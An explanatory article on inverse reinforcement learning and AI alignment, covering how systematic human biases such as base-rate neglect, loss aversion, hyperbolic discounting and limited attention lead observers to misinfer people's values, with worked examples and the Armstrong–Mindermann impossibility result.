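# Inferring values from non-normative human choices in inverse reinforcement learning

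## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates what someone values from what they do. The estimate always depends on a model of how that person turns values into actions. The usual model assumes that people choose nearly as well as they could, apart from some random mistakes, but real people depart from it systematically. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A model could predict each day that this person will smoke tomorrow, and almost always be right, while wrongly assuming that they value smoking above not smoking. The correct predictions would not reveal the mistake, and an assistant that acted on the assumption would bring the person cigarettes even though they want to quit.

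### Rewards, policies and planners

IRL researchers usually describe the chooser (the person or simulated agent whose behaviour they observe) as acting in a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the chooser in each state, and the probability that each action will lead to each possible next state. It also includes a reward function, which assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the chooser values it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, and difficult shots have less certain results. The reward function subtracts one point for every stroke.

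A policy is a full description of what the chooser does in each state, either as one fixed action or as a set of probabilities over actions. Its value is the total reward the chooser can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors in that process. A golf champion and a beginner can have the same reward function, since both want to take the fewest strokes, but play very differently because their planners differ.

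Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. IRL goes the other way, in three steps:

1. Assume a planner.
2. For each candidate reward function, work out how probable the observed choices would be if the chooser had that reward function and that planner.
3. Update. Candidates that made the choices probable gain credence and the others lose it, in line with Bayes' rule: P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R), where P(R) is the credence in reward function R beforehand.

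Many algorithms return only the single reward function that fits best, rather than the full distribution. Both approaches use a planner in the first step, and that planner does not come from the data.

Researchers infer a reward function, though copying the behaviour would be simpler, because the reward function can carry over to new circumstances. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function usually still applies or needs only an extension to the new states. If a road closes, a driver's habitual route is no help, but the driver's trade-off between time and distance can still be used to choose a detour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a simulation in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs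 of a four-legged robot "ant" after training. The ant trained by imitation failed completely, while the one with a transferable reward function learned to crawl. Rawat and Rust also report that Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A copied policy repeats a person's mistakes, such as the smoker's, in the situations where the person made them. But a reward function transfers to new situations, so if it rewards those mistakes, a capable system will pursue them there too, and probably more efficiently than the person did.

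### The Boltzmann formula

A planner that always picks the best action is too strict for real data, because a single slip in the record would rule out the chooser's true reward function. Much IRL work therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are chosen more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a to the chooser, including the immediate reward and any reward the chooser can expect afterwards. The sum runs over all the options b on offer. The constant β (beta) sets how reliably the chooser picks the better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the chooser gets closer to always picking the option with the highest value. Computer scientists call this rule softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

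Suppose someone picks a doughnut over a salad on 70% of days. With two options the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

ln( P(doughnut) / P(salad) ) = β × ( V(doughnut) − V(salad) )

The left side is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the observer assumes β = 1, the doughnut is worth 0.85 more than the salad. If the observer assumes β = 2, the gap is 0.42, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference in value to produce the same split. Changing β to any other positive value changes only the size of the gap. The observer would therefore rank the doughnut first even if the person would say on reflection that they would much rather eat the salad.

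The formula has two common interpretations, and neither leads to the conclusion that the doughnuts were the mistake. In economics, as Rawat and Rust explain, it describes a chooser who makes no errors. On each occasion, each option's value gets a random bonus that the chooser can see and the observer cannot, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The salad days are then days on which the person wanted salad more. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used the formula as a model of imperfect optimisation, which makes the salad days mistakes.

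### Random and systematic error

The formula allows for random error. These mistakes go in all directions, so over many choices people still pick the better option more often, and more data improves the observer's estimate. Systematic error pushes choices the same way each time, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

The doughnut record shows how fast this happens. Suppose β = 1 and two candidate reward functions start with equal credence, one that puts the doughnut 0.85 above the salad and one that puts the salad 0.85 above the doughnut. Each doughnut day multiplies the odds in favour of the doughnut by 7/3, and each salad day divides them by the same factor. After ten days with seven doughnuts, the odds are about 30 to 1. After a hundred days with seventy doughnuts, they are about 500 trillion to 1. If the person values the salad more and keeps taking the doughnut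 because it sits next to the till, all of this confidence is in a misattributed value, meaning a preference that is attributed to the chooser but comes from an error in the assumed planner.

The observer could instead assume a different planner, in which being within reach adds 1.5 (an invented number) to the doughnut's pull at the moment of choice, and this extra pull is no part of what the person values. With β = 1, the calculation becomes 0.85 = V(doughnut) + 1.5 − V(salad), so the doughnut is worth 0.65 less than the salad, which reverses the ranking inferred from the same record. Both planners reproduce the 70% exactly, so the observer cannot tell from the lunches alone which one is right. Later work has proved this limit formally.

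Evans and colleagues describe this danger in general terms. When an observer models a systematic bias as unstructured noise, an option that a person wants but repeatedly fails to take looks like one they don't want. They address this by putting the bias into the planner, as the invented figure of 1.5 does, and estimating its strength together with the person's values.

### Normative and descriptive models

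A normative standard is a rule for how people ought to reason or choose. The probability calculus and expected utility theory are examples. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A descriptive model represents how people actually reason and choose, whether or not they ought to do so. Boltzmann rationality is close to a normative standard because it describes a person who tries to choose the best option but makes random errors.

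Ho and Griffiths (2021), reviewing cognitive science for engineers, explain that the normative assumption has lasted because it generalises. Once an engineer knows a person's utilities, expected utility theory predicts that person's choice in any new situation. But Ho and Griffiths add that "this assumption turns out to be false". From the 1970s onwards, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists documented ways people violate the theory's axioms. Much of that research produced lists of biases tied to particular situations, and it is hard to know in advance which of them will apply in a new one. An observer using IRL needs a planner that is accurate about people and also applies outside the setting where it was measured, but improving accuracy has often reduced generality, and vice versa.

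Some descriptive models are general enough to write as formulas, and these fit into IRL fairly easily. Under expected utility theory with Boltzmann noise, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to exp(Σ p·u(x)), where p is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its utility. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive model, replaces p with π(p), the weight people give to that probability, and allows different value functions for gains and losses. This changes the planner but not the three steps of the inference.

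A choice is non-normative when it departs systematically from a standard for how choices should follow from a person's values and beliefs, such as expected utility theory. The theory doesn't specify which values to have, so a person who loves doughnuts, eats them on most days and is content with that hasn't violated it. Often an observer can recognise a departure only by knowing what the person values, which is what the observer set out to learn. An observer can recognise some departures without that knowledge. Evans and colleagues mention a person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, and who switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. This person's later choice conflicts with their earlier plan however much they value money.

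### From optimal choosers to AI alignment

Early work did not allow for errors in the observed choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They were mainly concerned that many reward functions make any given policy optimal, including, trivially, one that assigns zero to everything. To choose among them, they preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is reasonable when observing an expert but works poorly for someone who sometimes makes mistakes. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions.

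A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) explicitly allowed for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. Its method finds a probability distribution over whole routes that matches drivers' average use of each road feature, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and adds no other preference among routes. In the resulting Boltzmann formula, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The researchers fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 53% of held-out trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven, compared with 43% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. This tests only prediction, so the model could score just as well if it mistook drivers' bad habits for what they want.

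Their paper also gives an example of how much the planner matters, even between two versions of noisy rationality. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the Boltzmann formula applies to whole routes, each gets a third of the trips. If it applies to one turn at a time, the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Suppose a driver uses all three equally, but the observer assumes the turn-by-turn version with β = 1. The driver takes the shared stretch twice as often as the separate route, so the observer infers that the routes along it are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more. The driver has no such preference, so the inference is wrong even without any temptation or false belief.

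In 2009, Baker and colleagues brought the same method into psychology under the name Bayesian inverse planning. They claimed that people interpret one another by expecting approximately rational action and inferring the goal from the action. This can be a good description of how people interpret others even when the people they observe do not choose rationally.

The question became pressing in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what humans want, because nobody knows how to write human values down as a list of rules. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally defines the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. A robot that misjudges what the human values is therefore mistaken about its own objective.

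Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), consider asking people about their values instead of watching them, but biases also distort people's answers. They define human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They cite news feeds trained on clicks instead of deliberate preferences as an existing case without this correction. In IRL, the correction has to come from the planner, which must separate what the person wanted from the mistakes they made in pursuing it.

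That assumes people have a definite reward function to separate from the planner. Irving and Askell quote an objection by Sugden, who denies that a human being is a rational agent enclosed in an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, some people may have no settled reward function underlying their choices, and the division between reward function and planner is partly the observer's invention. Irving and Askell still think a right answer usually exists, although they are unsure whether fully reflective values are well defined for actual humans. The smoker is an easy case because the description includes the wish to quit, which a record of cigarette purchases would not show.

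## How people choose in laboratory studies, and the models that describe it

Experimenters can set the probabilities, payoffs and delays that people face, so they can calculate what someone who followed a normative standard would choose. Psychologists and economists have used this to measure how people depart from the standards and to write formulas for the departures. Using such a formula as the planner in IRL matters most where its predictions differ greatly from near-optimal choice. In one medical example, using the formula changes the estimate of what a patient wants by a factor of ten.

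### Neglecting the base rate

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes a question he put to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. In a certain region, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have cancer and for 9% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of these test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or 9.2%. But 60% of the gynaecologists put this probability between 80% and 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%. An article from the Association for Psychological Science reports a similar spread in a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, in which physicians' estimates ranged from 1% to 90%.

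Most of the gynaecologists gave too little weight to the base rate, meaning how common the disease is before anyone takes a test. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness before the test by the strength of the evidence, which here is 0.90/0.09, or 10. Grether proposed a descriptive version in 1980 that adds two exponents:

odds after the test = (strength of evidence)^q × (odds before the test)^r

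With q = r = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The odds before the test are 1 to 99, so the odds afterwards are 10 to 99, which is 9.2% again. If q = 1 and r = 0, the base rate has no effect and the odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. If q = 0 and r = 1, the test result has no effect and the answer stays at 1%. The last two settings give answers close to the two common wrong ones.

Some doctors may instead have answered 90% because they confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. This question can't separate the two explanations, but a question about a test with a 30% false positive rate could. Ignoring the base rate would then give 75%, while the confusion would still give 90%. An observer needs to know which mistake a doctor made to predict how that doctor would read other tests.

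The belief matters for IRL when someone acts on it. Suppose treatment benefits patients only if they are ill, but they bear the burden of its side effects and trouble either way. A patient accepts treatment when their estimated chance of being ill times the benefit exceeds the burden. After a positive result, a patient who believes the chance is 90% accepts whenever the benefit is more than about 1.1 times the burden. An observer who assumes the patient reasons correctly puts the chance at 9.2% and infers from the same acceptance that the benefit is more than about 11 times the burden.

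Suppose the patient values the benefit at three times the cost. At the true probability of illness, the treatment's expected benefit is only 0.28 times its cost, so the patient would turn it down if they understood the test. The observer instead infers that the patient has a very strong desire to be cured. An assistant using the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio consistent with the choice would then recommend similar treatments for other illnesses whenever the chance of illness exceeded 9%, although the patient's threshold is about 33%.

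Adding Boltzmann noise to the model doesn't correct the estimate. Suppose C = 1, B = 3 and β = 1, and many patients with these values face the same decision. Because they believe the probability is 90%, they accept with log-odds of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, or about 85% of the time. An observer who thinks the probability is 9.2% can match that rate only by inferring a benefit of about 29. With more data, the observer therefore goes from concluding that the benefit is "at least 11" to a precise estimate that is almost ten times too high.

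The observer can't simply scale everyone's estimates down, because some of the gynaecologists answered 1%. A patient with that belief refuses treatment unless the benefit is at least 100 times the cost. If they value the benefit at 50 times the cost, they refuse, and the observer wrongly concludes that they value it at less than 11 times the cost.

An observer who asked patients what they believe could put 90% into the formula and recover the correct threshold of 1.1. After Gigerenzer's training session, 87% of the gynaecologists could translate the percentages into counts of women and calculate the right answer. One session on statistics is unlikely to have changed how much they valued their patients' health, so a change in their decisions would suggest that their planner had changed. Gigerenzer attributes the improvement to the fact that counts already include the base rate, which a reader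 of percentages has to multiply back in. So r isn't a fixed trait of a doctor, and an observer who measured it on percentages would mispredict the same doctor reading counts.

### Risk and losses

People can also know the probabilities and still weigh them unevenly. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the certain $100. Prospect theory, in the cumulative version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, describes such choices with two functions. The first turns an amount of money x, measured as a gain or loss from a reference point, into a subjective value:

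v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^b for losses

Exponents a and b below 1 make each extra dollar count for less as the gain or loss grows. The constant λ is loss aversion, and above 1 it makes losses count for more than equal gains. The second function turns a probability into a weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

When c is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. If a gamble has several possible gains, the theory weights each one by applying w to the chance of winning at least that amount, then subtracting w of the chance of winning more. It weights losses in the same way, using the chance of losing at least a given amount and a separate exponent.

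Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical participant were a = b = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and c = 0.61 for gains. With these numbers, an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61, so the $130 gamble has a subjective value of 44, compared with 57.5 for the certain $100. A 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5%. If someone pays for a 1% chance at a prize, an observer who assumes they weight that chance at 1% will therefore overestimate how much they want the prize by a factor of about five.

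Expected utility theory has its own explanation for caution, which is that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this can't account for caution over small bets without absurd results. Take someone who refuses a coin toss that would lose them $10 or win them $11. If U is the utility of total wealth and W is current wealth, the refusal means

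U(W + 11) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 10)

Each dollar of the possible gain is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each dollar of the possible loss. If the person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, and extra dollars never become more valuable as wealth rises, the value of a dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of what it was with every additional $21.

This decline compounds quickly. If one unit is the value of a dollar at the person's current wealth, the next $21 is worth at most 21 units, the $21 after that at most 19.1, and so on. The infinite series adds up to only 231 units, so no gain can be worth more than that. Below current wealth, each dollar becomes more valuable at the same rate, and a loss of $168 takes away at least 240 units. The person must therefore refuse a coin toss that could lose them $168, no matter how much they could win. *Resolving Rabin's paradox*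 (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) reports that Rabin's tighter version of this rough calculation lowers the figure to $100.

In another example, from Kőszegi and Rabin, a person has a standard utility function and $1 million in lifetime wealth. If this person turns down a coin toss to lose $500 or gain $550, the utility function implies that they would also turn down one to lose $4,000 or gain $100 trillion. Nobody would refuse the second bet, but Barberis, Huang and Thaler found that most of the MBA students, financial advisers and very rich investors they asked refused the first.

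An observer who assumes expected utility and estimates U from small bets will therefore conclude that people are nearly indifferent to large sums. An assistant that managed their savings on this basis would reject a coin toss to lose $200 or gain $20,000. A model with loss aversion avoids this result. With λ = 2 and no other distortion, the $10 bet has a value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4.5, so the person refuses it, while the $200 bet has a value of +9,800, so they accept it.

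Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether loss aversion causes people to refuse small favorable bets. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam a coin toss to lose €10 or gain €11, and 88% refused. When the researchers adjusted the odds to cancel out each student's measured probability weighting, 87% refused. Utility was close to linear over such small amounts, and the measured loss aversion was about 2. Students also chose between a safe option and a risky one under two descriptions with the same final amounts. When one possible outcome was described as a loss of €10, 78% took the safe option, compared with 62% when every outcome was described as a gain.

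Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. The drop from 78% to 62% supports them, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a majority still chose the safe option when the choice was framed without losses. They attribute this remaining caution to the way people weight probabilities of gains. For IRL, the comparison rules out any planner that depends only on final wealth, because such a planner can't produce different choices from identical final amounts. The comparison doesn't settle whether λ belongs in the planner, as it would if loss aversion is a mistake, or in the reward function, as it would if loss aversion reflects something people really care about.

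### Robots that expect risk aversion

Kwon and colleagues built prospect theory into robots that work with people. In their first study, 30 participants recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, or pay a fine for returning the car late if they stopped. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how much participants knew about it, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds.

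Most participants stopped in every condition. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping was the better choice, and the Boltzmann and prospect theory models fitted the data equally well. When the chance was 5%, stopping was the worse choice by the researchers' payoffs, and the prospect theory model fitted much better. Participants chose the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart, so they weren't choosing carelessly.

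Part of this advantage is built into the comparison. Whatever the value of β, the Boltzmann formula never predicts that people will choose the option with the lower expected reward more than half the time. The formula therefore has to fail when most people choose that option, and a model with several more free parameters can hardly do worse. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

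In their second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average, but most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable one. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, prospect theory would also get this wrong, because it overweights the 20% chance of success and gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7, against 14.0 for the stable one. The researchers had to fit the parameters to the survey answers to reproduce the preference, which suggests that a planner measured in one experiment may not describe choices in another.

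Ten people then built towers with the real robot, once with each model, and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the model that accounted for risk aversion, it reached for the right cups more often, its partners finished sooner, and its arm travelled a shorter distance because it got in their way less.

These robots already knew the rewards and the probabilities, whereas an observer using IRL has to infer the rewards. In the yellow-light case, when the light was unlikely to turn red, drivers stopped, under the fitted model, because they exaggerated both the risk and the cost of running a red light. But a driver may dislike running red lights for reasons that a $500 ticket doesn't cover, such as the danger to other people. If so, the researchers' payoffs were incomplete, and stopping was not a mistake. Asking people about their attitude to risk may not show which explanation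 is right. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, presented in 2024, reports an online experiment in which people underestimated how much risk they were willing to take.

### Choosing between now and later

In 1981 Thaler tested whether people discount later rewards by a constant factor. He asked participants how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, whereas a constant factor would give the same rate each time.

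A hyperbolic curve describes this pattern better:

V = x / (1 + k·D)

Here x is the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. The curve drops quickly over the first days and then flattens. It doesn't fit Thaler's answers perfectly, since k would have to fall from 4 per year for the one-month question to 0.57 for the ten-year one. But that is a sevenfold change, while a constant discount rate would have to change eighteenfold.

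The curve also produces the reversal that Evans and colleagues describe, in which a person chooses between $100 and $110 a day later. With k = 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67 today, so the person takes the $100. When the $100 is 30 days away, it is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the person plans to wait. They change their mind once the $100 is less than five days away. In Kirby and Herrnstein's (1995) study with real rewards, 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shortened.

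A constant discount factor can't produce both choices. Taking the $100 today requires a factor below 0.909 per day, and waiting the extra day for the $110 a month from now requires one above it. An observer who sees mainly immediate choices will infer the lower factor, which makes a dollar in 30 days worth less than 6 cents today and a dollar in a year worth practically nothing. The observer would wrongly conclude that the person is almost completely indifferent to their own future, and an assistant acting on that conclusion would give up the person's pension for a small payment now. If the observer also sees the choices about next month, they have to attribute the contradiction to Boltzmann noise, and the estimate depends on which kind of choice is more common in the record.

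Replacing the constant factor with a descriptive model removes the contradiction, but the choice of model still affects what an observer infers. Economists often use a simpler formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies one extra discount to everything that isn't immediate and a constant factor after that. With an extra discount of 10% and almost no further discounting, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so the person takes the $100. When both payments are a month away, the extra discount applies equally to both, so the person prefers the $110. The hyperbola with k = 0.2 predicts the same two choices, but it values a dollar in 30 days at 14 cents, while the quasi-hyperbolic formula values it at about 90 cents. To tell the two models apart, an observer would need to see choices between payments today and payments next month. Predicting how the person will deal with the temptation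 to take the earlier payment also requires knowing whether they expect it.

### Limited attention

People sometimes choose badly because they never considered a relevant fact. Resource rationality treats this as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Ho and Griffiths describe it as expected utility maximisation subject to computational costs and cognitive limits. Each way of thinking about a problem has a value:

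value of a way of thinking = expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the thinking

Suppose a shopper picks the first acceptable phone contract out of forty. If comparing them all would save $20 on average but take effort the shopper would pay $30 to avoid (both figures are invented), stopping early is the right decision. An observer who assumes the shopper compared all forty will infer that they prefer this contract to the other 39.

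Resource rationality is attractive for IRL because an observer who knows how much effort thinking takes can calculate where a person will do less of it, even in a new setting. The idea has some laboratory support in planning. In maze experiments that Ho and other researchers published in 2022, people planned a route around obstacles and then reported which ones they had noticed. They were more aware of the obstacles that mattered for a good route, as the model predicted.

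Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn this model of planning around to estimate what a driver overlooks. Their driver first forms a simplified mental picture M that contains only some of the objects on the road, and then follows the best plan for that picture. The probability of each picture is

P(M) ∝ exp( V(M) − |M| + Σ hᵢ·nᵢ(M) )

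V(M) is the reward the driver would actually get by acting as if only the objects in M existed. |M|, the number of objects in the picture, represents mental effort. The last term adds habits of attention: nᵢ(M) counts the visible objects of type i in the picture, and hᵢ is positive if the driver tends to notice that type and negative if they tend to ignore it. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative hᵢ for ice. When a driver is overtaking on a motorway, leaving a car parked on the verge out of the picture saves effort and doesn't change V(M), but leaving out a car in the overtaking lane could cause a crash.

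To estimate the habits from behaviour, Banerjee and colleagues calculate the probability of the observed route under each possible picture, weight these probabilities by P(M) and add them up. They then search for the values of hᵢ that make the observed routes most probable.

They tested this on simulated drivers only. The first test used a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty, but the car slipped sideways on it 40% of the time. The researchers created 1,000 drivers with random habits and gave the method 125 routes from each. It recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but did worse with parked cars. Overlooking a parked car risks such a large penalty that V(M) usually outweighs the habit, so drivers with very different habits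 behave alike. A dangerous bias can therefore be hard to detect in ordinary driving but still matter when the usual incentive to notice is weaker.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared their method with IRL on 100 routes by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the IRL model the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, then fitted a bonus for driving on ice, the driver's randomness and the discount factor. The icy routes could therefore be attributed to a liking for ice, noise or impatience, but none of these worked well. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best-fitting IRL driver mostly avoided the second one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers picked this layout to show that IRL can fail, so the result doesn't indicate how often that happens. Their method also had the advantage of using the model that generated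 the routes.

A final test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The surrounding vehicles followed paths that people had driven, but the car under study was controlled by a trained computer policy that could see only one other vehicle at a time. Across 215 simulated drivers, the method reliably recovered three habits of attention. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver, and more data beyond that brought little improvement.

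This shows that the calculation can handle realistic scenes, but not that human drivers attend to the road in this way. The simulated drivers kept the same mental picture for the whole trip, although real drivers shift their attention as they go. Banerjee and colleagues supplied the true reward function throughout and estimated only the planner. An observer of real people would need to estimate rewards and attention together, which they leave to future work.

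### What large choice data sets add

Researchers based the formulas for risk, time and attention on their ideas about how people choose. With enough data, a machine learning system can find patterns that researchers haven't thought of. Ho and Griffiths use two competitions to show how more data shifted the advantage toward machine learning. In the first, held in 2015, entrants received people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict choices for new pairs. Models by psychologists and economists mostly beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known heuristics. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning models did better.

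Peterson and colleagues then collected choices for more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and published their analysis in 2021. They kept the structure of each classic theory but used a neural network, a flexible function learned from data, to fill in the parts the theory leaves open. For expected utility, the network learned the utility function. For prospect theory, it also learned the probability weights. Ho and Griffiths report that these learned versions outperformed the best formulas previously proposed within each theory. When it could use all the data, a network not constrained by any theory outperformed every existing theory. A mixture of classic theories performed equally well with far less data.

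The unconstrained network, the most flexible predictor in this comparison, takes in the features of both gambles together and returns the probability that people will choose one over the other. It doesn't have to assign each gamble its own value, so a gamble's appeal can depend on the alternative. This is a difficulty for IRL, because IRL is used to find a reward function that stays the same when the alternatives change, and the network doesn't contain one.

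Researchers can make such a network easier to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues worked with the Moral Machine data set, in which people made more than 10 million decisions about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. Ho and Griffiths report that the team used a machine learning model to find where a simpler, readable model went wrong, then improved the readable model until it predicted people's decisions about as well. This produced a list of features that influence the decisions, but someone still has to judge which of those features people would endorse as reasons and which merely swayed them.

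Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, extends this approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. They further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models in nearly all the experiments. Bowers and colleagues objected that accurate prediction doesn't make Centaur a model of the human mind, and pointed out that it can repeat far longer sequences of digits than people can hold in short-term memory. A planner without such human limits may predict choices poorly in situations that the training experiments didn't cover.

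Even a model that perfectly predicted the choice of the patient with the positive test would not explain it. A network trained on thousands of such decisions could learn that 85% of patients accept treatment. That figure fits patients who value the benefit at three times the cost and believe they are 90% likely to be ill, but it fits equally well patients who value the benefit at 29 times the cost and understand the test. Data on their choices after a lesson like Gigerenzer's would distinguish the two groups, because the first group would mostly start refusing treatment and the second would keep choosing as before.

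## Proofs that choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An observer can use a lesson in statistics to distinguish patients who misread a test result from patients who badly want a cure, but only by assuming that the lesson changes what patients believe and not what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the observer always needs some assumption of this kind. Even if the observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, before and after every possible lesson, any set of values would be consistent with those choices.

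### An ambiguity that more data cannot remove

IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is that adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best. This ambiguity is harmless, because an assistant that assigns a reward of 1 to a doughnut and 2 to a salad will serve the same lunches as one that assigns them 10 and 20.

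The other ambiguity comes from seeing too few environments. Someone who walks to work past a bakery every day may like the bakery or may be taking the shortest route. If roadworks make that street the longer way, an observer can tell which by seeing whether they still take it. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching an optimal chooser in a wide enough range of environments.

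Their result needs the chooser to be optimal. Suppose the walker still passes the bakery after the roadworks begin. They may like the bakery, or they may be walking there out of habit, and each further test raises the same question again. Armstrong and Mindermann study this third ambiguity. They give the observer complete knowledge of the person's policy, π, which assigns one action to every state, so neither noise nor a shortage of data can be to blame. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy:

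p(R) = π

A planner and reward function that satisfy this equation are compatible with the policy. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner forms a compatible pair with that reward function. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. The policy therefore rules out no reward function.

In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the policy under each candidate reward function, which is a sum over planners:

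P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This sum is undefined without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy does tolerably well under every reward function, so an assistant cannot play safe by following one. They measured regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, and showed that for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The proof uses the reward function R with the widest gap, G, between its best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by r, it beats the worst by G − r. Under −R, the reward function with every sign reversed, the worst policy becomes the best, so the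 assistant falls short by G − r. Either r or G − r must be at least half of G.

### Five explanations for the same lunches

Suppose the doughnut eater faces only two situations, and always takes the doughnut in the canteen, where it sits next to the till, and the salad at home. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that produce exactly this behaviour. The first pair keeps the invented numbers from the earlier example.

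| Explanation | Rewards in the canteen | Rewards at home | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | doughnut 0, salad 0.65 | doughnut 0, salad 0.65 | Takes the option with the higher reward, after adding 1.5 to whatever is next to the till |
| Indifferent | both 0 | both 0 | Takes the doughnut in the canteen and the salad at home, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | doughnut 1, salad 0 | doughnut 0, salad 1 | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
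| Anti-greedy | doughnut −1, salad 0 | doughnut 0, salad −1 | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | doughnut 0, salad −0.65 | doughnut 0, salad −0.65 | Reverses the sign of every reward, then does what the sensible planner does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair describes someone who wants nothing and acts by rote. The greedy pair describes someone who wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy pair describes someone who fails at every step. The reversed pair has as much structure as the sensible one, so it isn't degenerate, but it describes someone who dislikes salad and is drawn to whatever they like least.

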